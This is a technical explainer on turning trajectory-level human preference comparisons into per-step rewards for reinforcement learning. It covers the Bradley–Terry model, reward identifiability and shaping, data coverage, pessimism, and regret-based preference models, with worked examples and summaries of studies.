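# Converting trajectory-level human preferences into per-step rewards for reinforcement learning

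## Trajectories, preferences, rewards and data coverage

Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards to train an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, to make a series of decisions. The standard algorithms use a reward after every step, but people who judge an agent's behaviour rarely supply one. Instead, they compare two complete runs, or two complete answers, and pick the better one. Each comparison gives only one bit of information, which must be converted into a reward for each step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that two research groups independently introduced learning from such comparisons in 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later.

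Suppose a household robot brings tea to a table in three steps. It grips the cup, carries it across the room and sets it down. In one recording, the robot holds the cup by the handle, walks slowly and sets down a full cup. In another, it holds the cup by the rim, walks fast and sets down a half-empty one. A person watches both recordings and prefers the first.

Several reward schemes are consistent with that answer. A grip reward gives 1 for taking the handle, a pace reward gives 1 for walking slowly, and a full-cup reward gives 1 for setting down a full cup. Each gives 0 for everything else. The preferred run totals 1 and the other run totals 0 under all three, so this comparison cannot distinguish them. They can give different totals for behavior that neither recording contains. For example, a robot that takes the handle and walks fast gets 1 under the grip reward and 0 under the pace reward,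 while its full-cup reward depends on whether the tea stays in the cup.

### The decision process

The usual formal model is a finite-horizon Markov decision process. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, set it up in a typical way. An episode has H steps, and H is the horizon. At step h the agent is in a state s_h and takes an action a_h, and the transition probabilities P_h(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h) produce the next state. Every episode begins in the same state s₁. States at different steps count as different states, which amounts to writing the clock into the state. A trajectory is the whole record:

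τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H)

For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt and its complete response. In the token-level decision process, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

A per-step reward r_h(s_h, a_h) depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call such a reward Markovian, and they call it non-Markovian if it also depends on earlier parts of the trajectory. The return is the sum along the trajectory:

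R(τ) = r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H)

Researchers usually apply a discount factor to later rewards when episodes have no end, so that the sum stays finite. They can use the undiscounted sum when the horizon is fixed.

A policy π assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and J(π) is the average return of the trajectories it produces. Three further functions break that average down by step:

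- The value V_h^π(s) is the average reward still to come from step h onwards, for an agent that is in state s and follows π.
- The Q-function Q_h^π(s, a) is the same average for an agent that first takes action a in state s and only then follows π.
- The advantage A_h^π(s, a) = Q_h^π(s, a) − V_h^π(s) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state, counting future reward.

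The robot shows why it matters to distinguish these quantities from the reward. Suppose the full-cup reward is the true one and the robot always walks fast. The cup arrives full every time if the robot grips the handle, and half the time if it grips the rim. Neither grip earns any reward itself, but Q is 1 for the handle and 1/2 for the rim. If the policy picks each grip half the time, the value before gripping is 3/4, and the advantages are +1/4 for the handle and −1/4 for the rim. The reward comes entirely at the last step, although the grip chosen at the first step affects the chance of earning it. A person who objects to the rim grip may be reacting to the final reward or to the choice of grip.

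Most theory of offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from a fixed dataset, assumes a recorded reward at each step. Ren and Xie point out that real records often lack these rewards and may hold only a final score, whether a proof passed, or whether a patient recovered. Such an outcome label is one number for a whole trajectory, and in their basic model its average equals the return. A preference provides even less information, only one bit for each pair of trajectories.

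### From returns to preference probabilities

Something has to connect the bit to the returns. Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that Kaufmann and colleagues give, the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁))) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, used as the link function that turns a difference in returns into a probability. Equal returns give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent, 2 about 88 percent and 3 about 95 percent. To fit a reward, one writes R as a sum of per-step rewards with adjustable parameters and chooses the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable (maximum likelihood).

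The formula can also be used to calculate the gap in return between two runs from how often a person prefers one to the other. If they prefer the first in 73 of 100 showings, the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. The probabilities depend only on these gaps, so raising every return by 5 doesn't change them.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a judge whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model is more informative than a judge who never errs. Error-free judgments reveal only the order of the returns, while Bradley–Terry errors also reveal the distances between them, because the judge errs more often when two returns are close. This extra information depends on the exact shape of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise do not provide it. Real people's errors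 presumably don't follow the logistic curve exactly.

The curve also flattens at the ends, which makes large leads hard to tell apart. The worse trajectory wins about seven times in a thousand when the lead is 5 and two or three times in a thousand when it is 6, so distinguishing these leads takes a great many comparisons of the same pair. Guarantees for learning from preferences therefore tend to include a constant that grows as the curve flattens.

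### Three questions that are easy to run together

Learning a good policy from trajectory comparisons raises three questions: whether any per-step reward explains the preferences, whether the comparisons determine that reward if it exists, and whether a policy trained on the estimated reward will perform well. A positive answer to one does not guarantee a positive answer to the others.

A per-step reward that matches the preferences may not exist, even with only two states and two actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses an example with states s₀ and s₁ and actions a₁ and a₂, in which the good trajectories take a different action in each state and the bad ones repeat the same action. A matching reward would have to make both good totals, r(s₀, a₁) + r(s₁, a₂) and r(s₀, a₂) + r(s₁, a₁), higher than both bad totals, r(s₀, a₁) + r(s₁, a₁) and r(s₀, a₂) + r(s₁, a₂). This is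 impossible because the two good totals together contain the same four rewards as the two bad totals, so their sums are equal.

The problem comes from the choice of state. If the second state records the first action, a reward of 1 for doing something different solves it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise describes constructing a richer state to resolve a counterexample to Markovian reward. A richer state cannot help when preferences are cyclic. If a person prefers trajectory A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores for the three trajectories can reproduce the cycle. A general preference model can still represent it, because such a model is a table or function of pairwise win probabilities that need not come from any score.

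If a reward does exist, more comparisons would separate the grip, pace and full-cup rewards, because each ranks some pair of runs differently. Some ambiguity would remain with any amount of data, and Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much for endless episodes with discounting. Unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories do not determine the reward on transitions that no episode can reach. They also cannot rule out potential-based shaping, which adds to each step's reward the change in a function of state from the current state to the next. If people can also compare fragments of any length, shaping is ruled out and only the rewards on impossible transitions remain undetermined, because comparing a single step with an empty fragment measures that step's reward directly.

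The remaining ambiguity in the reward often does no harm. All rewards consistent with unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons have the same best policies in the environment where the comparisons were made, so any of them can be used to find the best policy there. Skalse and colleagues note an exception when the judge never errs and the environment involves chance. Knowing that a full cup beats a half-full cup, and that a half-full cup beats a broken one, does not settle whether the robot should risk breaking the cup for a chance of delivering it full. That depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and a flawless judge's comparisons give only the order. The ambiguity can also do harm when the environment changes, because transitions that no episode could reach before may become reachable, and the learned reward for them is arbitrary.

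Those results assume infinite data. Finite data matters for the last question, about the policy. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that the usual procedure fits a reward model to rank trajectories correctly, but then uses it for a different purpose, to guide an agent's training. The model can fit the recorded trajectories very well and still be wrong about those the new policy produces, because the fitting step doesn't penalise errors on the new trajectories.

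Guarantees about the policy also require realizability, the assumption that the true reward lies in the class of functions that the fitting procedure searches. If every reward in the class depends only on the grip, none of them can penalise spilt tea, however many comparisons are collected. Ren and Xie assume realizability for the reward. For value functions, realizability is not enough. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, recall a 1996 result that a standard method for estimating Q can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter class that contains the true Q. The method fits a sequence of functions, each to targets built from the previous one, and some of those targets can fall outside the class. The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that the target built from any function in the class is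 also in the class. Unlike realizability, completeness can fail when the class is enlarged, because the new functions create new targets that may lie outside it.

### Coverage

How far can a policy stray from the data before an estimate becomes worthless? Write μ for the behaviour policy, the one that produced the dataset, and d_h^π(s, a) for the probability that policy π visits state s and takes action a at step h. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two measures of the distance. State-action concentrability looks at one step at a time:

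C_sa(π) = the largest value of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a) over all steps h, states s and actions a

Trajectory concentrability looks at complete trajectories:

C_traj(π) = the largest value of P^π(τ) / P^μ(τ) over all trajectories τ

In a simple example, a task has 10 independent steps, each with a right and a wrong action, and no action affects any later state. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. The policy of interest always takes the right action, so it is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to be right at any step, and C_sa is 2. The behaviour policy gets all 10 steps right with probability 1/1,024, and the policy of interest always does, so C_traj is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 30 steps, C_sa is still 2, but C_traj exceeds one billion.

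Of 1,000 recorded trajectories, about 500 take the right action at any given step. On average, about one takes the right action at every step, and there is a 38 percent chance that none does.

C_sa never exceeds C_traj. Many trajectories pass through the same state-action pair, and the pair's ratio is a kind of average of their ratios, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Jiang and Xie use an even simpler example, with one state and two actions, to show how much this gap can matter. Importance sampling, which evaluates a new policy on old data, reweights each trajectory by the product of the action-probability ratios along it. If each ratio can be as large as C_A, the product can be as large as (C_A)^H, and the amount of data required grows with it. Yet the problem is easy, because every trajectory keeps returning to the same state and the data from all of them can be pooled.

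Pooling works only when trajectories share states. Jiang and Xie also describe the opposite extreme, a tree in which every action leads to its own branch. There, the last state-action pair identifies the entire trajectory, and C_sa equals C_traj. The token-level decision process has this form if the state is the entire text so far, because two different texts never merge. So for language models, a bound in terms of C_sa helps only to the extent that a reward model or value function treats different texts as alike.

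The choice between the measures matters when people compare whole trajectories. A model fitted to trajectory-level labels has a small error on the total rewards of recorded trajectories. Jia and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the far smaller C_sa is enough to bound the error for other policies, even if the data cover those policies' whole trajectories poorly.

All-policy coverage is demanding because it requires a bounded ratio for every policy under consideration. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, gives the example of Go, where almost every combination of position and move is reachable under some policy, so the bound grows with the number of positions. In Jiang and Xie's tree, the bound is at least the number of actions raised to the power H, however the data are collected. Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover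 only one comparison policy, usually the best one. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use the ratio for the best policy to describe the mix of data. A ratio of 1 means the data are pure expert demonstrations, and higher values mean that more of the data come from other behaviour.

### Pessimism

Data that covers only the best policy is not enough for the obvious algorithm, which picks the option with the highest estimated reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues explain the failure with a one-step problem. A safe option always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky option gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 1/4. Suppose the dataset holds 99 trials of the safe option and one of the risky option. With probability 1/4, the risky trial gives a reward of 1. The estimates are then 1/2 for the safe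 option and 1 for the risky option, so the algorithm picks the risky option even though its mean reward is lower.

The problem gets worse with more alternatives. With ten risky options, each tried once, the chance that at least one of them returned a reward of 1 is about 94 percent. A space of policies holds far more than ten thinly covered candidates, and a search for the highest estimate is very likely to select one whose estimate is high by luck. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the loss need not shrink with more data. For any expected loss below 0.3 and any dataset size of at least 500 samples, there is a problem in which the best option supplies over 90 percent of the data and choosing the option with the highest average reward still has that expected loss.

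Pessimism changes the rule. Before comparing the options, subtract from each average a penalty that is large for rarely tried options:

b(a) = √( ln(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

N(a) is the number of trials of option a, |A| is the number of options and δ is the tolerated probability of error, which Rashidinejad and colleagues set to one over the sample size. With 100 trials and two options, the penalty is about 0.17 for the safe option and 1.73 for the risky one. The scores become 0.33 and −0.73, so the safe option has the higher score.

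Pessimism works with single-policy coverage because the penalised score is a lower confidence bound, meaning that, with high probability, every option's true mean lies above its score. The chosen option has the highest score, so its true mean is at least the best option's score. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best option's true mean and that option's score, here about 0.17. This bound does not depend on how well the data cover the other options. Jiang and Xie give the argument in general form. The same argument applies to a comparison with any other well-covered option, so when the data contain little of the best behaviour, a pessimistic algorithm can still compete with the best behaviour that they cover well.

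The penalised rule isn't always the fastest. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the best option makes up more than half of the data, copying the most frequent choice reduces the error exponentially in the sample size. The penalised rule's guaranteed error bound shrinks only as one over the square root of the sample size. No single penalty setting is optimal both for such data and for less expert data, so choosing the optimal setting requires knowing in advance how good the data are.

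Over many steps the same idea applies to whole explanations of the data. Keep every reward that is still consistent with the comparisons, score each policy by its return under the reward that is least favourable to it, and choose the policy with the best such score:

π̂ = the policy π that maximises the minimum of J_r(π) over all rewards r consistent with the data

Suppose the grip, pace and full-cup rewards are the only candidates for the tea robot. Taking the handle and walking slowly earns 1 under all three. Taking the handle and walking fast earns 0 under the pace reward, and taking the rim and walking slowly earns 0 under the grip reward. A pessimistic method therefore selects the behaviour that the person already approved. This may be needlessly slow. If only the full cup matters and holding the handle is enough to keep the tea in, walking fast would work just as well, but one comparison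 gives no reason to assume that.

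## Fitting a per-step reward that sums to the preference score

The most direct way to turn comparisons into per-step rewards is to assume such rewards exist and fit them. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a reward. It is trained by maximum likelihood so that its rewards, summed over each trajectory, predict the recorded choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Earlier experiments of this kind used much simpler tasks and modeled the reward as a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

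The main obstacle was the amount of human time required. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can grade all of it. A fitted network can score every step with very little computation, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of the agent's experience.

### The training loop

People in these experiments did not compare complete trajectories. They compared segments, which are runs of consecutive steps, here lasting one to two seconds on video. Three processes run side by side:

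1. The current policy acts and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the sum of the rewards that the network predicts.
2. A program cuts pairs of segments out of those trajectories and shows them to a person, who picks one, declares a tie or says that the two can't be compared. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment, and the program discards pairs that the person can't compare.
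3. Supervised learning refits the reward network to the comparisons collected so far.

As the policy improves, it produces new behaviour for people to compare, and their comparisons correct the reward in the situations the policy now reaches.

The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model with segments in place of whole trajectories. Write R̂(x) for the sum of the network's rewards over the steps of segment x. When x beats y, the cross-entropy loss for that comparison is

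loss = −ln σ(R̂(x) − R̂(y))

Suppose the two segments have 25 steps each and equal predicted totals. The predicted probability is 1/2 and the loss is about 0.69. The derivative of the loss with respect to a step's reward is −1/2 for every step of the winner and +1/2 for every step of the loser. If each step had its own adjustable reward, the fit would therefore raise all 25 rewards in the winner and lower all 25 in the loser by the same amount. A single comparison doesn't show which step decided the person's choice, so the network can learn to distinguish steps only across many comparisons. If a kind of step appears equally often in winners and losers, its reward is raised and lowered about equally, while a kind that appears mostly in winners ends up with a high reward.

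Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward networks, usually three, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons. They asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, although choosing pairs this way worsened performance on some tasks. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better segment is obvious. With this assumption, a lead of 5 in total reward gives a predicted probability of about 94 percent instead of 99, and the prediction never exceeds 95 percent.

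### Robots and Atari games

The first experiments used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged body run. The researchers withheld the true reward from the agents but used it to measure the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge that always chose the segment with the higher true reward, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

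Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the four-legged robot, however, they did much better than the simulated ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright robot. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

The seven Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, and their answers usually worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse. With simulated answers, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong*, learned more slowly on *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, and never matched it on *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. With human answers, the *Qbert* agent failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the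 driving game *Enduro*, training on human answers beat ordinary training on the game's score. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

The method could also teach behaviour that nobody had written a reward for. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

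Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of the method at a time. One of these, which replaced segments with single frames on the robot tasks, bears on how much a comparison reveals about single steps. With 700 simulated comparisons, performance changed greatly, and the researchers concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer segments were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. The judge was simulated, so human confusion can't explain the result. When single frames are compared, it is clear exactly which steps the preference is about, but each comparison covers only two steps.

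The other ablation collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the fitted reward captured only part of the true reward. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they repeated the same volley indefinitely. Fixed data that lacks particular combinations of actions can also mislead a policy, a problem the pessimistic algorithm FREEHAND addresses.

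Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing preferences with outcome labels, fitting the network to each segment's true total reward by least squares. Preferences worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to fit. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better.

### What the sums leave undetermined

The fit depends only on the difference between two segments' total rewards, so adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect it when the segments have the same length. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the network's rewards to average zero before training the policy.

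The constant is harmless when every episode has the same length, because it raises every policy's return equally. It can do harm when the agent can affect the length. Suppose the tea robot's episode ends when it sets down the cup, which earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, delivering in 3 steps and delivering in 10 both return 1. Add 1 to every step, and the quick delivery returns 4 while the slow one returns 11, so the robot now does better by taking longer. Christiano and colleagues removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour because such endings reveal something about the goal, and fixing the length also made the constant harmless. Comparisons between segments of different lengths would determine the constant, since adding c to every step changes the gap between a 10-step and a 3-step segment by 7c.

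Potential-based shaping is harder to spot because it moves reward between steps. Take a trajectory with two steps, from a start state to a middle state and then to an end state. Give the middle state a potential of 5 and the other two a potential of 0:

| | Start to middle | Middle to end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Change in potential | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 6 | −4 | 2 |

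The original rewards favour both steps equally, while the shaped rewards make the first look excellent and the second terrible. Comparisons of complete trajectories can't tell them apart. Writing Φ(s) for the potential of state s, the changes along any trajectory cancel in the middle:

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_H)] = Φ(s_end) − Φ(s₁)

If every trajectory starts in the same state and the potential is zero at the end, shaping adds the same amount to every total. If people compare trajectories with different starting states, the potential must be equal at all of those states for shaping to leave the comparisons unchanged. If they only compare trajectories that share a starting state, the potential can differ between starting states.

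The cancellation usually fails when segments can start and end anywhere. Suppose a person compares the first step of the example with the second. The original rewards predict that the person will choose each step half the time, but the shaped rewards give the first step 10 more reward than the second and predict that the person will choose it more than 99.99 percent of the time. Repeating this comparison enough times can therefore distinguish the two sets of rewards. In general, shaping leaves the predicted preference unchanged only if the potential changes by the same amount from start to end in both segments.

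Skalse and colleagues left open how much ambiguity remains when people can't compare segments of every length, but overlapping segments give part of the answer for equal lengths. A 25-step segment and the segment that starts one step later share 24 steps, so the preference between them depends only on the first step of the earlier segment and the last step of the later one. Such comparisons link the rewards of steps 25 apart. If a chain of these links connects every state-action pair to every other, and the reward doesn't depend on the time step, unlimited comparisons leave only the constant undetermined.

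This method assumes that people judge a segment only by the rewards inside it. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. People may still favor a segment because it ends in a promising position, and the regret account of preferences is based on that possibility.

### Which ambiguities leave the best policy unchanged

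Shaping doesn't change the best policy, even though it changes the reward for almost every step. Add up the shaped rewards from state s to the end of an episode. The potentials cancel again, which leaves

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term depends on the state but not the action, so every action in a given state loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Their advantages also stay the same, because the state's value falls by that amount.

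Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a difference of potentials to the reward preserves the best policy, and that other changes may not unless one assumes more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also preserves it.) They trace some well-known failures of hand-designed rewards to bonuses that don't come from a potential. For example, a robot that gets 1 for each step towards the table and loses nothing for each step away can collect reward forever by walking back and forth. If the bonus is a difference of potentials, each step back subtracts the reward that the step forward added.

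More changes become safe once the environment is known. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition. A new reward r′ has the same best actions as r if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

r′(s, a) + γ · (average of Ψ at the next state) ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is a best action under r. Here γ is the discount factor and Ψ acts as the value function for the new reward. Potential-based shaping meets this condition, but so does lowering the reward of an action that is already inferior by 100. Comparisons would reveal the second change, because it alters the total of any trajectory that contains the action. They therefore determine more about the reward than the best policy requires.

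The first limit on the shaping guarantee is that the potential terms must use the same discount factor γ as the policy's training, so the safe addition is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state. Christiano and colleagues summed rewards over a segment without discounting but trained their policies with discount factors of 0.995 for robots and 0.99 for Atari. Suppose an undiscounted fit contains the potential of 5 from the example. The agent gains 5 on entering the middle state and loses 5 on leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the loss by 100 steps shrinks it to about 1.8, so the agent has a reason to stay in the middle state.

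The environment must also stay the same if the network takes only a state and an action as input. Suppose the agent in the example can also take a side route with rewards of 0 and then 3. Under both the original and the shaped rewards, the side route returns 3 and the middle route returns 2, so the side route is best. Suppose the environment then changes, and the action that used to lead to the middle state now leads straight to the end. That action's true reward is 1, but the network still gives it 6, and the −4 no longer follows. The policy picks that action over the side route and gets a true return of 1 instead of 3.

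Shaping also affects how fast an agent learns, even when it leaves the best policy the same. In the unchanged environment, an agent that has not yet learned what follows the first step sees 6 for the middle route and 0 for the side route. It must learn about the later −4 and 3 before it can choose correctly. A helpful potential instead brings reward closer to the actions that earn it, which may be why the fitted rewards on the robot tasks sometimes worked better than the true ones.

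### Credit within a segment

Real datasets are far too small to determine every step's reward. For example, 500 comparisons of 64-step segments provide 500 bits of information about up to 64,000 steps.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, tested how much this matters on ten simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door. Their network estimates advantages instead of rewards, but they fit it in the same way, to the sum over a segment. They then trained policies by weighted imitation, in which a policy copies the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that the network rates highly. In the usual version, each action's weight comes from its own estimated advantage. In PAWS, every action in a segment gets the same weight, which grows exponentially with the segment's total. The table gives average success rates for two kinds of network:

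| Comparisons | Network | Weight from the whole segment | Weight from each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple feedforward | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Simple feedforward | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

Imitating all the recorded actions equally, without using preferences, succeeded 46 percent of the time on the smaller dataset and 57 percent on the larger one. So with 50 comparisons, using the per-step estimates was worse than using no preferences at all, although the same networks' segment totals still helped.

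Segment length also mattered. The two versions are identical when a segment has one step. As segments got longer, the per-step version deteriorated sharply, with most of the drop occurring by a length of about 16, while PAWS stayed much more stable. Taranovic and colleagues also compared how the trained policies and an expert policy ranked behaviour. The average rank correlation was low for both versions, at 0.22 for PAWS and 0.05 for the per-step version, where 1 is perfect agreement.

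The data suited PAWS because each recording came from one of four policies with different levels of skill, so a good segment tended to be good throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that per-step weights would probably do better if good and bad actions were mixed at random within a segment, because PAWS copies the bad actions along with the good. Most of the labels were simulated. In a small test with ten people and two tasks, PAWS with the simple network beat the best rival method by 86 percent to 77 on one task and by only a point on the other.

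Another option is to keep per-step rewards and add information about which steps matter. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that rewards fitted to plain sums were almost flat within a segment, even where the true reward rose sharply at a few decisive moments. They say this happens because the loss stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one is ahead. That is an overstatement, since the gradient when the preferred segment's summed reward is ahead by 1 is still more than half as large as at a tie. A more convincing cause is that the loss pushes equally on the reward of every step in a segment.

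Gao and colleagues' remedy uses one expert demonstration. For each recorded step, a program finds the most similar step in the demonstration, and closer matches get larger weights in the segment's sum. On one task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of fitted and true rewards, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 4.46 to 0.48. The divergence doesn't show whether the right steps got the high rewards, so the success rates are better evidence. With 200 simulated comparisons, the average success rate over eight manipulation tasks rose from about 42 percent to 69 percent. On a sweeping task, the success rate was 23 percent with comparisons alone, 17 percent with imitation of the demonstration alone, and 75 percent with both.

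## Reading preferences as regret

The summed-reward fit assumes that people judge a segment only by the rewards inside it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. In their model, people tend to prefer the segment with less regret, which is the return its actions lose compared with optimal actions.

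### What regret measures

Write V*, Q* and A* for the value, Q-function and advantage of an optimal policy. If transitions are deterministic, the regret of one step is

V*(s_t) − [r_t + V*(s_{t+1})]

The first term is the most the agent could still earn before the step. The bracket is what the step earned plus the most the agent can earn afterwards, which is Q*(s_t, a_t). The regret of the step is therefore V* − Q*, or −A*(s_t, a_t). It is zero for a best action and positive for any other. Over a segment of k steps, the values of the states in the middle cancel:

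regret = −[A*(s₀, a₀) + … + A*(s_{k−1}, a_{k−1})] = V*(s₀) − [r₀ + … + r_{k−1} + V*(s_k)]

The probability of preferring segment x to segment y is then σ(regret(y) − regret(x)). This model adds only the change in V* from the start of each segment to its end to the summed-reward model. The addition is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives from safety towards the wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash costs 20, a scrape costs 5 and nothing else matters:

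| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Reward inside the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Best value at the end | −20 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 20) = 20 | −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that people will choose the car heading for the wall more than 99 percent of the time, while the regret model assigns an even higher probability to the opposite choice.

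The models' predictions also differ when the reward stays constant until the end, as in chess or a race to a goal. If every step has a reward of −1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2. The regret is 0 for the first pair and 4 for the second, because each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the return and regret models give identical preference probabilities when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The start values cancel, and the end values are zero. So in a deterministic task with one starting state, it makes no difference whether people who compare whole trajectories judge return or regret. The choice of model matters when they compare fragments or when chance affects the outcome.

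When chance is involved, a step can turn out better or worse than its average. Knox and colleagues still define regret in terms of advantages, so luck doesn't affect it. Buying a lottery ticket at bad odds has positive regret even if the ticket wins.

### What regret comparisons determine

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons of all segments of a given length determine the set of optimal policies, even if the judge never errs. The segments with zero regret rank highest and are exactly those that contain only optimal actions, so they show which actions are optimal in every state.

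Preferences based on regret also show whether a risk is worth taking, which even error-free preferences based on summed reward do not. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky action loses 10 half the time and wins a prize the other half. The risk is worth taking for a prize of 11 but not for a prize of 9. A judge who compares clips by regret prefers both risky clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, even the clip in which the agent loses, and prefers the safe clip to both when the prize is 9.

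Even in a deterministic environment, preferences based on the summed rewards of short segments can fail to identify the best policy. For example, an agent might choose between a one-step shortcut with reward −10 and a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps has reward −4, but the shortcut is better if each has reward −6. In both cases, a judge who compares the rewards of single steps without error prefers either detour step to the shortcut.

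Regret comparisons are more informative here because the judge has already worked out which choice was better. To rank a losing gamble above a safe choice, for example, the judge has to know that the gamble was worth taking.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by recruiting participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and teaching them to run a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the episode. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin added 1, and a roadblock subtracted 1. The instructions presented these rewards as dollars. Participants drove the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 50 participants and 1,812 comparisons remained.

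The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate each segment's summed reward and regret. They fitted only a scaling factor for each model and measured the average cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons. The loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50 percent every time. At these losses, the models typically assigned probabilities of about 54 and 57 percent to the participants' actual answers. The regret model describes the preferences better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Some of the loss is unavoidable because participants could answer "same", and no prediction can have a loss below 0.69 on that answer.

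A second test isolated the influence of start and end states. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The summed-reward model predicts no such correlation, so this is more direct evidence against it than the gap in loss.

The regret model's advantage extended to the learned policies when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the comparisons into small training sets and fitted a reward to each. With sets of about 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With 181 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected extra comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

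Fitting regret is harder than fitting sums of rewards, because each update to the candidate reward can change the best policy, V* and Q*. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again at each update by preparing a library of policies and calculating how often each one would meet each feature of the grid. The value of a library policy under a new reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the highest values in the library approximate V* and Q*. They tested this only on grids, with rewards that were weighted sums of known features.

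### What the judge has to know

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best play. The delivery grid partly tested this assumption, since the designers made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to work out. Still, the participants had learned the exact rewards and practised the task. People who judge an unfamiliar robot, or a proof in a field they barely know, may have little idea what the best play is.

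The model also assumes that people prefer a good decision with a bad outcome to a lucky mistake. The study couldn't test this because nothing on the grid happened by chance. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

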